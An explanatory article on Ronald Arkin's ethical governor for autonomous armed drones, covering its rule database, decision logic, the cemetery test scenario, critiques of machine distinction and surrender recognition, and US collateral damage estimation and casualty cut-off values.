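# Ethical governors in autonomous systems: how they enforce constraints and how collateral damage is measured

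## What is an ethical governor?

An ethical governor is a component of an autonomous system that sits between the system's decision-making and its actuators, such as motors and weapon releases. It checks each proposed action against explicit rules, then permits, changes or blocks it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built the first prototype with his students in 2009, for a simulated armed drone. Researchers have since applied the idea to care robots, robots whose behaviour they can verify mathematically, and robots that run on language models.

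In one run of the 2009 simulation, a fixed-wing drone flies a set route with authority to attack enemy troops and vehicles inside two marked zones. In one zone it detects a group of enemy soldiers, who are attending a funeral in a cemetery. The behavioural controller, the part of the software that proposes actions, issues a command to attack. Arkin's group had set it to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor's ability to block attacks could be tested. The command goes to the governor before it reaches any weapon. The governor's rules prohibit attacks on targets close to cultural property, and the prototype counts a cemetery as cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack. The drone resumes its route, and its planning software receives a notice of which rule applied.

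According to Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), computer scientists generally consider this prototype the first working implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

### The comparison with Watt's governor

The ethical governor is named after the governor on a steam engine. On James Watt's engines, this was a pair of spinning weighted balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up, partly closing the steam valve and slowing the engine. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner treat the fast, reactive layer of a robot's software as a "behavioral engine" and the governor as the device that keeps it within ethical bounds.

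The analogy with Watt's governor describes an ethical governor's purpose better than how it works. Watt's governor responded directly to the engine's speed, whereas an ethical governor depends on other software to establish facts such as whether the people below are soldiers and whether the ground is a cemetery. If that information is wrong, the governor will still apply its rules correctly, but to false information.

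Arkin and his co-authors also define the governor's job in set notation. P is the set of all responses the robot could make, and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of lethal responses that break a rule. The robot must never carry out a response in P<sub>l-unethical</sub>. If the controller produces one, the governor replaces it with the null response ø, meaning the robot does not fire, or with an acceptable alternative. The governor must also notify the planning software, which can look for another course of action, and warn the operator of the possible violation. A lethal response must break no prohibition (what the robot must never do) and fulfill at least one obligation (what the mission orders require).

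Arkin's group kept the governor separate from the controller to create a deliberate bottleneck, where the software must pass a second check before it uses a weapon. A separate governor also interacts little with the rest of the system, so an engineer can add it to a robot that plans ahead or to one that only reacts. The rules also stay readable, because each is stored in a database with a plain description of the law or order behind it, so the system can show an operator why it blocked an attack.

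This design limits the governor to working with what the controller proposes. Dennis and Fisher observe that most systems of this kind are reactive, meaning that they veto or rank proposals from the underlying software but do not propose alternatives themselves. Arkin's governor does a little more than veto, because it can search for a less harmful way to carry out an attack that the rules allow, but it cannot propose that the drone do something other than attack.

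### The legal terms behind the rules

Arkin based the prototype's rules on military orders and the laws of war, which are the treaties and customs that limit how parties to a conflict may fight. Distinction, which Arkin calls discrimination, is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Military necessity requires that force serve a legitimate military purpose, but in the prototype the term means a target's priority on a scale from 1 to 5. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians or civilian property from an attack on a military target. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a force may use weapons on a given mission.

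### Origin of the design

Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, the magazine Communications of the ACM reported. The grant was smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department. He called the idea "a hard sell" and recalled being surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room when he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting.

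The project's first year was spent on a survey of opinion, the second on design and the third on building and testing. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), summarises the survey, an online questionnaire for soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, in open warfare or in covert operations. Some 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which is roughly what a governor provides. But 69% also expected robots to make wars easier to start, a concern that no governor addresses. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion.

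A technical report of 2007 set out the design over 117 pages. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, called it fascinating and reproduced its conclusion, in which Arkin described his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The architecture in that report has four parts:

- The ethical governor checks each lethal action after the controller has proposed it, and suppresses or changes any that break a rule.
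- Ethical behavioural control puts the same limits inside the controller, so that fewer forbidden proposals arise in the first place.
- The ethical adaptor, which uses a computational model of guilt, withdraws weapons from the robot when observed harm exceeds predicted harm.
- The responsibility advisor makes clear to the human operators, starting before the mission, who is answerable for the robot's use of force.

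So Arkin wanted both the bolted-on component and a well-behaved controller. However, the grant's final report lists prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, but none of ethical behavioural control. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the advisor in detail.

The prototypes ran in MissionLab, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. MissionLab takes a high-level plan and executes it with teams of simulated or real robots, according to the lab's project page, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*.

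Arkin described the theory and the prototypes in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in May 2009. He could not say whether the Defense Department meant to use any of this work. He told *Communications of the ACM* that researchers hand in a project and get "little or no feedback".

### The claim that machines could outperform soldiers

The engineering is based on a hypothesis that Arkin summarized for The New York Times in November 2008: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can." The quote now appears on the publisher's page for Routledge's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin says he does not believe an unmanned system will be perfectly ethical in battle, but he believes it can behave more ethically than soldiers do. If it does, fewer noncombatants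 will die and less of their property will be destroyed.

His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a US Army mental-health survey in Iraq, for which a team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006. It was the first survey in the series to include questions about ethics. Arkin takes these figures, among others, from its report:

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
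|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the two groups together said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels. This matters to Arkin because machines lack anger.

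Arkin gives six reasons for thinking a robot could do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. They can also avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which Arkin cites as a partial cause of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Future robots may have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and they could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot in a mixed team could also record and report violations by anyone in it, and its presence alone might discourage some.

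### Objections to the claim

Arkin draws stronger conclusions from the alarming survey figures than they support. HuffPost reported in May 2007 that officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, so the answers do not describe American troops in general. The team also wrote its ethics questions from scratch, which left no earlier results for comparison, as Reed and Jones (2013) point out in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*. The published figures also do not quite match. For soldiers alone, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give 13% for needless damage to property and 6% for hitting or kicking. They also say 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while Arkin's figure implies 55%.

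Many of the answers concern attitudes rather than actions. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, made this point when she presented the results. She said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited leadership and training. Her reassurance is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who reported mistreating somebody, but she was right that a soldier who would permit torture on a questionnaire has not necessarily tortured anyone.

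Human conduct can also improve. Warner and colleagues assessed a training session of 60 to 90 minutes in Iraq. A team under the division's psychiatrist built the session around clips from war films, and unit leaders taught it from a script. Before the training, 13.6% of a sample of 397 soldiers from one brigade reported damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily. About three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample of 421 did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The researchers had no untrained comparison group, and the two samples came from different stages of the deployment, so the training may not account for the whole change. Even so, a machine that outperforms the soldiers of 2006 might not outperform soldiers with better training. The study also supports Arkin's case in one respect, because the frequency and intensity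 of combat predicted misconduct more strongly than anything else the researchers measured, and combat does not wear down robots as it does people.

The device in the prototype also doesn't match the misconduct in the survey. Soldiers kick a detainee, smash furniture during a house search or cover for a friend face to face, often without firing a shot, while a governor on an armed drone checks weapon releases. It would prevent the acts in the survey only if robots took over the patrols and searches, a far larger change than making a drone safer.

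The most serious problem with Arkin's claim is that soldiers' frequent failures do not show that a machine would succeed. The claim compares two error rates, but Arkin had only rough figures for soldiers and none for robots. His reasons describe advantages a robot could have, not how often its software would mistake a farmer for a fighter. Reed and Jones add that several of these advantages could help people directly. Software that gathers information quickly and without anger could present it to a human soldier, who would then decide. They concede that nobody had tested this in the field either.

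Arkin accepts much of this. "It is too early to tell whether this venture will be successful," he writes, and he lists the ability to tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. Arkin and colleagues go further, admitting that reliable target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They assume it anyway because they believe better sensors and faster processing will eventually make it possible. The test scenarios were built on the same assumption. Dennis and Fisher note that Arkin's group gave the governor the relevant information in advance, including which figures on the ground were the enemy.

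## How does the governor decide whether an action is allowed?

Once the governor has the facts, it needs only a few lines of logic to decide whether an action is allowed. Arkin's group uses the Greek letter rho for a response, so ρ<sub>lethal-ij</sub> is lethal response j in situation i, such as the release of one weapon. The governor allows that response only if it belongs to P<sub>l-ethical</sub>, the set of permissible lethal responses. In the 2009 design, the governor could replace a forbidden response only with the null response ø. The 2012 version by Arkin and colleagues added a second substitute, the acceptable alternative.

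The governor evaluates only lethal responses, so a command to turn or climb needs no permission. A list of rules, which Arkin's group calls the constraint set C, determines whether a lethal response is permissible. Any attack that complies with C counts as ethical for this machine, even if C is incomplete.

### What a rule contains

Each rule in C is a record with seven fields. The rule that stopped the attack on the funeral looks like this:

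| Field | What it holds | The cemetery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Short description | A name for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order behind the rule | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
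| Classification | A class, used to put the rules in order | Absent from the published example |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The governor uses each constraint's type, active flag and logical form to decide whether an action is allowed. The description is for human readers, and nothing in the constraint's record ensures that it matches the logical form the software evaluates.

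Arkin's group wrote the prototype's logical forms in propositional logic, which joins whole true-or-false statements with words such as AND and NOT. They think a fairly simple logic is enough because the requirements and prohibitions in the laws of war and the rules of engagement are relatively clear. They consider deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission, more suitable for robots in healthcare or in intimate contact with people.

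The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement, which rarely change, and it contains only prohibitions. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which include both prohibitions and obligations. Any requirement to fire therefore comes from the current mission's rules.

### One pass through the governor

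A cycle begins when the behavioural controller sends the governor a proposed response. A module called the evidence generator combines the proposal with the output of the robot's perception software, the mission's geographical limits and any outside intelligence. It then produces assertions, short statements such as "the target is inside the mission zone" or "the target is near a medical facility", and posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads.

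The constraint marshaller then fetches every active rule from the two databases and passes them to the constraint interpreter, a small logic engine based on the programming language Lisp. The interpreter matches the assertions on the blackboard to the statements in each rule and determines which rules are true. Arkin's group did not consider this engine essential, and a more sophisticated one could replace it.

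The last component, the lethality permitter, sits between the behavioural controller and the vehicle's actuators. If the interpreter sends it a suppression message, it blocks the lethal part of the command, and the planning software receives the rules that prevented the attack. Even if the rules allow the attack, the collateral damage estimator must find an acceptable way to carry it out before the permitter lets the command through.

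The governor rebuilds the blackboard on every cycle. If an enemy vehicle drives from open ground to the edge of a hospital, the assertions change on the next cycle, and the rules forbid an attack they allowed a moment earlier.

### The algorithm, line by line

The interpreter works through its tests in a fixed order:

1. Three preconditions must hold. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and somebody must have assumed responsibility. The algorithm runs only while all three are true.
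2. The target must be "sufficiently discriminated", meaning that the robot has identified it with enough certainty. If it has not, the algorithm contains no instruction to engage.
3. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one is enough to withhold fire.
4. If a prohibition is true, the governor checks whether a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded. If so, it changes the target's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. In any other case the robot holds its fire, reports the problem, replans and continues the mission.
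5. If no prohibition is true, at least one obligation must be. Without one, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.
6. If an obligation is true, the governor looks for a proportionate way to carry out the attack. If it finds one, the robot engages the target. If it does not, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.

Only the 2012 version explicitly includes the refusal in step 6. The 2009 listing went straight from optimising proportionality to engaging the target. The gap was mainly in the listing, because the prototype's estimator could already report failure and have the attack stopped.

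The whole test fits on one line. Let D stand for sufficient discrimination, f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>n</sub> for the active prohibitions, o<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>m</sub> for the active obligations, and R for the existence of a proportionate way to attack. While the preconditions hold, the robot may fire only if:

D AND NOT (f<sub>1</sub> OR … OR f<sub>n</sub>) AND (o<sub>1</sub> OR … OR o<sub>m</sub>) AND R

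This line means that no obligation can outweigh a prohibition, however important the target. Adding a prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted attacks, and adding an obligation can only enlarge it. If the mission's orders contain no obligations, the second bracket is false and the robot never fires. The law allows a force to attack a lawful target without obliging it to, but the governor is stricter and forbids a lawful attack that is not required.

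Missing information can make the governor more cautious or more permissive, depending on which fact is missing. If the perception software cannot tell what the target is, D is false and the robot holds its fire. But if the map omits part of the surroundings, such as a cemetery, the evidence generator does not assert that one is nearby, the prohibition evaluates to false, and the attack passes to the next test.

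Step 4 has a similar weakness. The algorithm checks for surrender only after it finds that a prohibition applies. A surrendering soldier in an open field therefore benefits only if the database contains a rule that protects him and the perception software has detected that he is surrendering.

### The cemetery scenario

Arkin and colleagues modelled the cemetery scenario loosely on a real event. When the drone identifies the soldiers at the funeral and the controller proposes an attack, the evidence generator posts assertions that include these four:

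- The target is within a mission zone.
- The robot has discriminated the target.
- The target is near a cultural landmark.
- The target is a muster, meaning a gathering of soldiers.

Three of the active prohibitions concern location. The first forbids engaging enemy units outside the mission's boundaries, and it is false because the soldiers are inside them. Another protects civilian hospitals, but it does not apply because the hospital in this simulation is in the other zone. The cultural property rule has two conditions joined by AND. The second and third assertions make both conditions true, so the rule is true and the attack is prohibited. The interpreter then sends its suppression message without checking whether the orders required an attack on the muster or how much harm a weapon would do.

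The cultural property rule tests whether a target is near a protected site, not whether the attack is predicted to damage the site. The rule's full description forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form forbids attacks on anything nearby. The logical form doesn't account for the weapon, so the rule gives the same result for a machine gun and a large bomb. It also doesn't specify a distance, so the evidence generator has to determine what counts as near.

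The rule would therefore block a precise attack that left every grave intact, which is unnecessary if the aim is to protect the cemetery. It would also not block an attack on a target just outside the chosen distance, even if the bomb were large enough to reach the graves. The prototype deals with the second case later, when the estimator tests the prohibitions again for each possible release position.

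The rule also protects the location rather than the mourners. If the same soldiers had held the funeral in an open field with their families present, this prohibition would not have applied, and only another rule or the harm calculation could have protected the families.

### The certainty threshold

Every decision to fire depends on the statement TargetDiscriminated. In the design, the perception software supplies a pair (p, λ) for each thing it detects, where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ (lambda) is a measure of certainty. Each class has a threshold, τ (tau), which can vary from mission to mission. The robot may treat a person as a combatant only if λ meets the threshold. The rules don't use λ itself, only the statement that the robot has discriminated the target, so they treat a target that barely passes the same as one that passes easily.

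Arkin and colleagues suggest that if the certainty is too low, the robot could use tactics that increase it, such as moving to get a better view, instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can take the time to do this.

But a threshold is only as good as the number it tests, and a high accuracy figure can mislead. Here is an invented example. A drone watches 1,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants and 900 are civilians. Its classifier is right 95% of the time on both groups. It correctly flags 95 of the combatants, but it also flags 45 of the civilians, which is 5% of 900. Of the 140 people it flags, 95 are combatants:

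95 / (95 + 45) ≈ 68%

Almost a third of the people this classifier identifies as combatants are civilians. The result depends heavily on who is present, even though the software stays the same:

| Share of people present who are combatants (invented) | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |

A certainty of 95% measured on a test range, where half the figures were soldiers, would therefore mean little in a market town. If only 10% of the people present are combatants, the classifier would have to identify both combatants and civilians correctly about 99.4% of the time for 95% of those it flags to be combatants. A stricter threshold would flag fewer civilians but miss more combatants, which is usually the better error for a governor meant to restrain the use of force.

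A second look would help if its errors were independent of the first look's. In the 10% case, about 98% of the people flagged twice would then be combatants. But the same error often recurs. For example, a farmer's long tool that looks like a rifle from one angle may well look like one from the next.

People can also be wrong when several sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through high-powered scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A system that raises its certainty each time another sensor agrees could make the same mistake.

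### Can a machine tell who is a combatant?

The labels combatant and noncombatant also simplify the law. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection when they are hors de combat (out of the fight). This covers anyone in the enemy's power, anyone left defenceless by unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected.

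A person's legal status depends on what they are doing and what has happened to them, and it can change within seconds. A villager may be a lawful target while he fires a mortar and a protected civilian afterwards. A wounded soldier who cannot fight may look much like one lying in ambush, and he may have had no chance to signal his condition. Recognising uniforms and rifles, even perfectly, is therefore not enough to determine whether someone is a lawful target.

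The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) argues that better sensors would not solve the problem of recognising civilians, because programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could turn into an algorithm. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Uniforms are little help, because many fighters in contemporary wars do not wear them. This objection applies to the governor because its rules treat TargetDiscriminated as already established, although it is the hardest judgement in the process.

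Other critics say the difficulty lies in understanding people. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy combatant, because that requires understanding the intentions behind their behaviour. Elsewhere, Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases and choice of training data could make autonomous weapons discriminatory. In the invented example, the classifier might misidentify civilians from some groups more often than those from others.

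The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2012) objects on different grounds in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He argues that the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. If he is right, even a machine with a perfect score would not satisfy the law, because no person would have made the required judgement. Better recognition answers Human Rights Watch's example but not Asaro's argument, which is about how to interpret the law.

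#### Surrender

*Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), gives the most detailed account of one such judgement, whether enemy soldiers are surrendering. Sparrow accepts that existing systems can distinguish a tank from a civilian car, and that in submarine warfare there may be no civilian objects to confuse with a target. He also suggests that a robot might find enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But this rule would not show whether the soldiers are still fighting. To determine that, the robot must recognise whether they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put up their hands.

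Surrender signals also differ between countries and types of unit, so a list of gestures would not be enough. Sparrow breaks surrender down into three intentions. A soldier must intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intend the enemy to see this, and intend to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. This fits the treaty text, which protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or who "should be recognized", as out of the fight.

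Feigned surrender makes it harder to recognize a real one. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a violation of the laws of war. If a robot accepted every signal of surrender, enemy troops could raise their hands whenever it approached and resume fighting once it left, but a robot that treated these signals as fake would kill people who had genuinely given up. Arkin's algorithm has a branch for a surrendered target, but it assumes that other software has already determined whether the target has really surrendered.

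Sparrow reasons that if people can recognise surrender, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in theory do so too, though he expects the problem to last for perhaps several decades. His position is more defensible than Human Rights Watch's flat statement about what a robot could not do. But part of his case is now dated. In 2015 he wrote that even the best computer vision systems could not reliably recognise objects from a moving vehicle. By 2026 Ramos, who opposes giving machines the decision to kill, describes battlefield sensors with "superhuman resolution" and bases his objection on judgement.

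#### Arkin's reply

Arkin holds robots to the standard of a human soldier, not perfection, and his argument does not require a machine to have a human's full moral faculties. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2014) treats it as an open question whether robots can follow the law as well as soldiers do.

Arkin's strongest point is that many civilian deaths in war have nothing to do with mistaken identity. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists reasons why people kill civilians, including revenge, profit, punishment, a lust for power and ethnic hatred. People who kill for these reasons often know exactly who their victims are. Arkin argues that artificial intelligence has no such motives and that engineers need not give it any. A robot could therefore kill fewer civilians than a soldier would, even if it was worse at recognising them.

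The argument is valid, but Arkin doesn't have the numbers it requires. His list also includes recklessness, error and accident, and he does not estimate the share of deaths due to each cause. He cites a study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Because these figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, they can't be used to work out how many civilians were killed deliberately. Commanders and governments also have some of the motives on his list, and they would still be giving the orders.

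Sparrow questions whether a robot should only have to recognise surrender as reliably as a soldier does. Such a robot would be no more likely to attack people who had given up, so replacing the soldier would make them no worse off, but he thinks we might reasonably expect more of a machine. If a robot only has to match soldiers, the threshold τ can be set from their error rate, provided someone measures it, but if it has to do better, data about soldiers can't determine by how much.

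#### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent writing has narrowed the disagreement by distinguishing between the places where an autonomous weapon might operate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) warns against "phantom concerns" that arise from misunderstandings of technology and military operations. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. This definition includes systems that have existed for decades, which makes it hard to maintain that no machine can ever comply with the principle of distinction.

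Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but he opposes using them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure in an upstairs window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He argues that more data and computing power will not resolve such cases, because software compares its input with statistical patterns and cannot judge what the input means. He would leave the decision to a person and let software combine sensor feeds and flag contradictions, which he thinks might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan.

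His examples show why the task is hard, but they are weaker evidence that machines can never do it. They come from his experience, not from tests of machines, and in his own case human judgement failed despite air support, radio communications and elite troops. A useful comparison would show soldiers and software the same scenes and count how often each mistook a civilian, a wounded soldier or a surrendering one for a lawful target. The scenes would need a realistic share of civilians, or the software could look far safer in the test than it would be in a town.

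## What counts as collateral damage, and how do armed forces estimate it?

An attack on a correctly identified enemy can still kill civilians nearby. The laws of war permit some of this harm and prohibit the rest, and armed forces have methods for estimating it before they attack. Arkin's governor makes a simplified version of this estimate using hypothetical weapon figures.

### The legal rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect its side effects on civilians, whether deaths, injuries, damaged property or all of these together, to be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Gillard (2018) calls the essence of this rule uncontroversial. The difficulty lies in deciding which harms and which military advantages to count.

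Article 57 also requires whoever plans an attack to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm. If the danger becomes apparent only once the attack is under way, they must cancel or suspend it. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes these treaties, considers incidental harm lawful only if the attackers took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. So even a few deaths can be unlawful if the attacker could easily have avoided them.

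The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it. The principle still applies because it is also part of customary international law, as Arai-Takahashi points out in *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity*. A state is responsible for an excessive attack, but an individual is criminally liable only if they knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

Both the civilian harm and the military gain in this comparison are forecasts. An attack that a commander expects to kill 40 civilians for a trivial gain is unlawful even if all 40 happen to have left the building. A high death toll does not by itself make an attack unlawful if the commander took every feasible precaution and had no reason to expect civilians. An investigator therefore has to find out what the commander knew and could have learned, as well as how many people died.

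There is no fixed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, Geoffrey Corn, a former US military lawyer, says that no table in law or doctrine equates a tank with two civilian casualties or a command post with five. An estimate can supply the expected civilian harm, but a person still has to weigh that harm against the military advantage.

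### How the US method works

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US method. It is instruction 3160.01B, which the Pentagon released under freedom-of-information law. A 2026 syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), for the five-day course that qualifies analysts, cites a newer edition of July 2024, so current practice may differ in places. The 2015 edition reduces the method to five questions:

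1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect?
5. Would that harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

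An analyst answers them by working through up to five levels, from coarse to fine:

| Level | What the analyst examines |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | The target's function, and everything civilian within one radius wide enough for nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory |
| 2. General analysis | The smaller area that precision-guided weapons, as a class, would endanger |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | The area that a particular weapon would endanger |
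| 4. Refined analysis | The likely damage to the types of building nearby |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The number of civilian casualties |

Each level produces a result of low or high. A low result at levels 1 to 4 means nothing civilian lies inside the hazard area for that level, so the analysis stops and the method supports an attack under that level's restrictions. After a high result, the analyst moves to the next level, which restricts the weapon and its use more tightly to shrink the hazard area. Some targets, including those with both military and civilian uses, go to level 5 regardless of earlier results.

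A low estimate still allows some risk of harm. At levels 1 to 3, the analyst accepts up to a 10% chance that an unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform, standing at the edge of the hazard area, will be seriously wounded. At level 4, the limit is 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings from blast. According to the instruction, nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown out by a blast, although observers have found it to be a significant danger to civilians.

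Level 5 is mostly multiplication. The analyst takes the floor area of each building at risk, the fraction of it within the hazard area, the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet for that kind of building at that time of day, and a casualty factor of either 1 or 0.25. Here is an invented example. An apartment block has 20,000 square feet of floor space, half of it at risk, with three people per 1,000 square feet at night and a casualty factor of 0.25:

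20,000 × 0.5 × (3 / 1,000) × 0.25 = 7.5 casualties

By day, with one person per 1,000 square feet, the estimate falls to 2.5. If 100 neighbours have taken shelter in the basement unseen, the estimate is still 2.5. Under the instruction, analysts must never present such a figure as a precise casualty count.

An analyst using this method would handle the cemetery in Arkin's scenario differently from the governor, whose rule depends only on distance. The instruction also lists cemeteries as protected sites, but the analyst still works out whether the weapon's effects would reach the cemetery and, if so, how many people are likely to be there. The answer can change with the weapon and the time of day.

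### What the method leaves out

The 2015 instruction excludes several causes of civilian harm:

- People whose presence nobody could predict, such as drivers and pedestrians passing the target.
- Weapons that malfunction or miss for reasons unknown in advance.
- Secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off hidden ammunition.
- Tank guns, machine guns and most guns and rockets fired directly from aircraft, which do not require an estimate at all.

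A footnote in the instruction may matter more than this list, because it attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. Identification is the first of the five questions, but the analyst only confirms that someone else has answered it. The method therefore assumes that the target has been identified correctly, as Arkin's governor does.

The military estimate also constrains attacks less than the one in Arkin's governor, which can stop an attack outright. Under the US instruction, the estimate should not be the sole reason to delay or prevent an attack on a lawful target, and other considerations may outweigh it. The French forces' joint doctrine centre similarly presents estimation as a tool to support decisions "rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014).

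### The casualty cut-off value

Until 2018, the analyst compared the level 5 estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the president or the defence secretary usually set for each operation. If the estimate exceeded the value, the result was classed as high and the decision went up to the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the value determined who could approve an attack, not whether it could take place. An estimate below the value did not make an attack lawful, because the commander still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

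The practice of setting a cut-off value grew out of a cancelled strike. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a US drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, later told the trade publication Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped the attack because four unidentified people were with Omar. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Months later, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on cut-off values in advance. In Gersten's account, one purpose was to give commanders a figure that would settle such arguments with lawyers, so the cut-off value began partly as a way to let strikes go ahead.

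The values were normally secret, and those that have become public come from leaks, former officers and anonymous officials:

| Operation | Reported value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, after the 2010 surge | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, during the surge there | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, against ISIS | 0 for most targets until late 2016 | Defense Daily |
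| Iraq, against ISIS | Raised to 5 | BuzzFeed News |
| Special operations drones, against ISIS | "Under 10", in one soldier's words | BuzzFeed News |

The entries on ISIS disagree partly because values could differ between forces and even between operations. A value of zero did not guarantee that no civilians would die. In March 2015, a strike with a value of zero on an ISIS checkpoint in Hatra, Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child.

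Israel has used comparable limits in Gaza. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day, Dawn reported from the same investigation. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military used contested methods to assess the risk to civilians, so the reliability of the 20-civilian limit depended on those methods.

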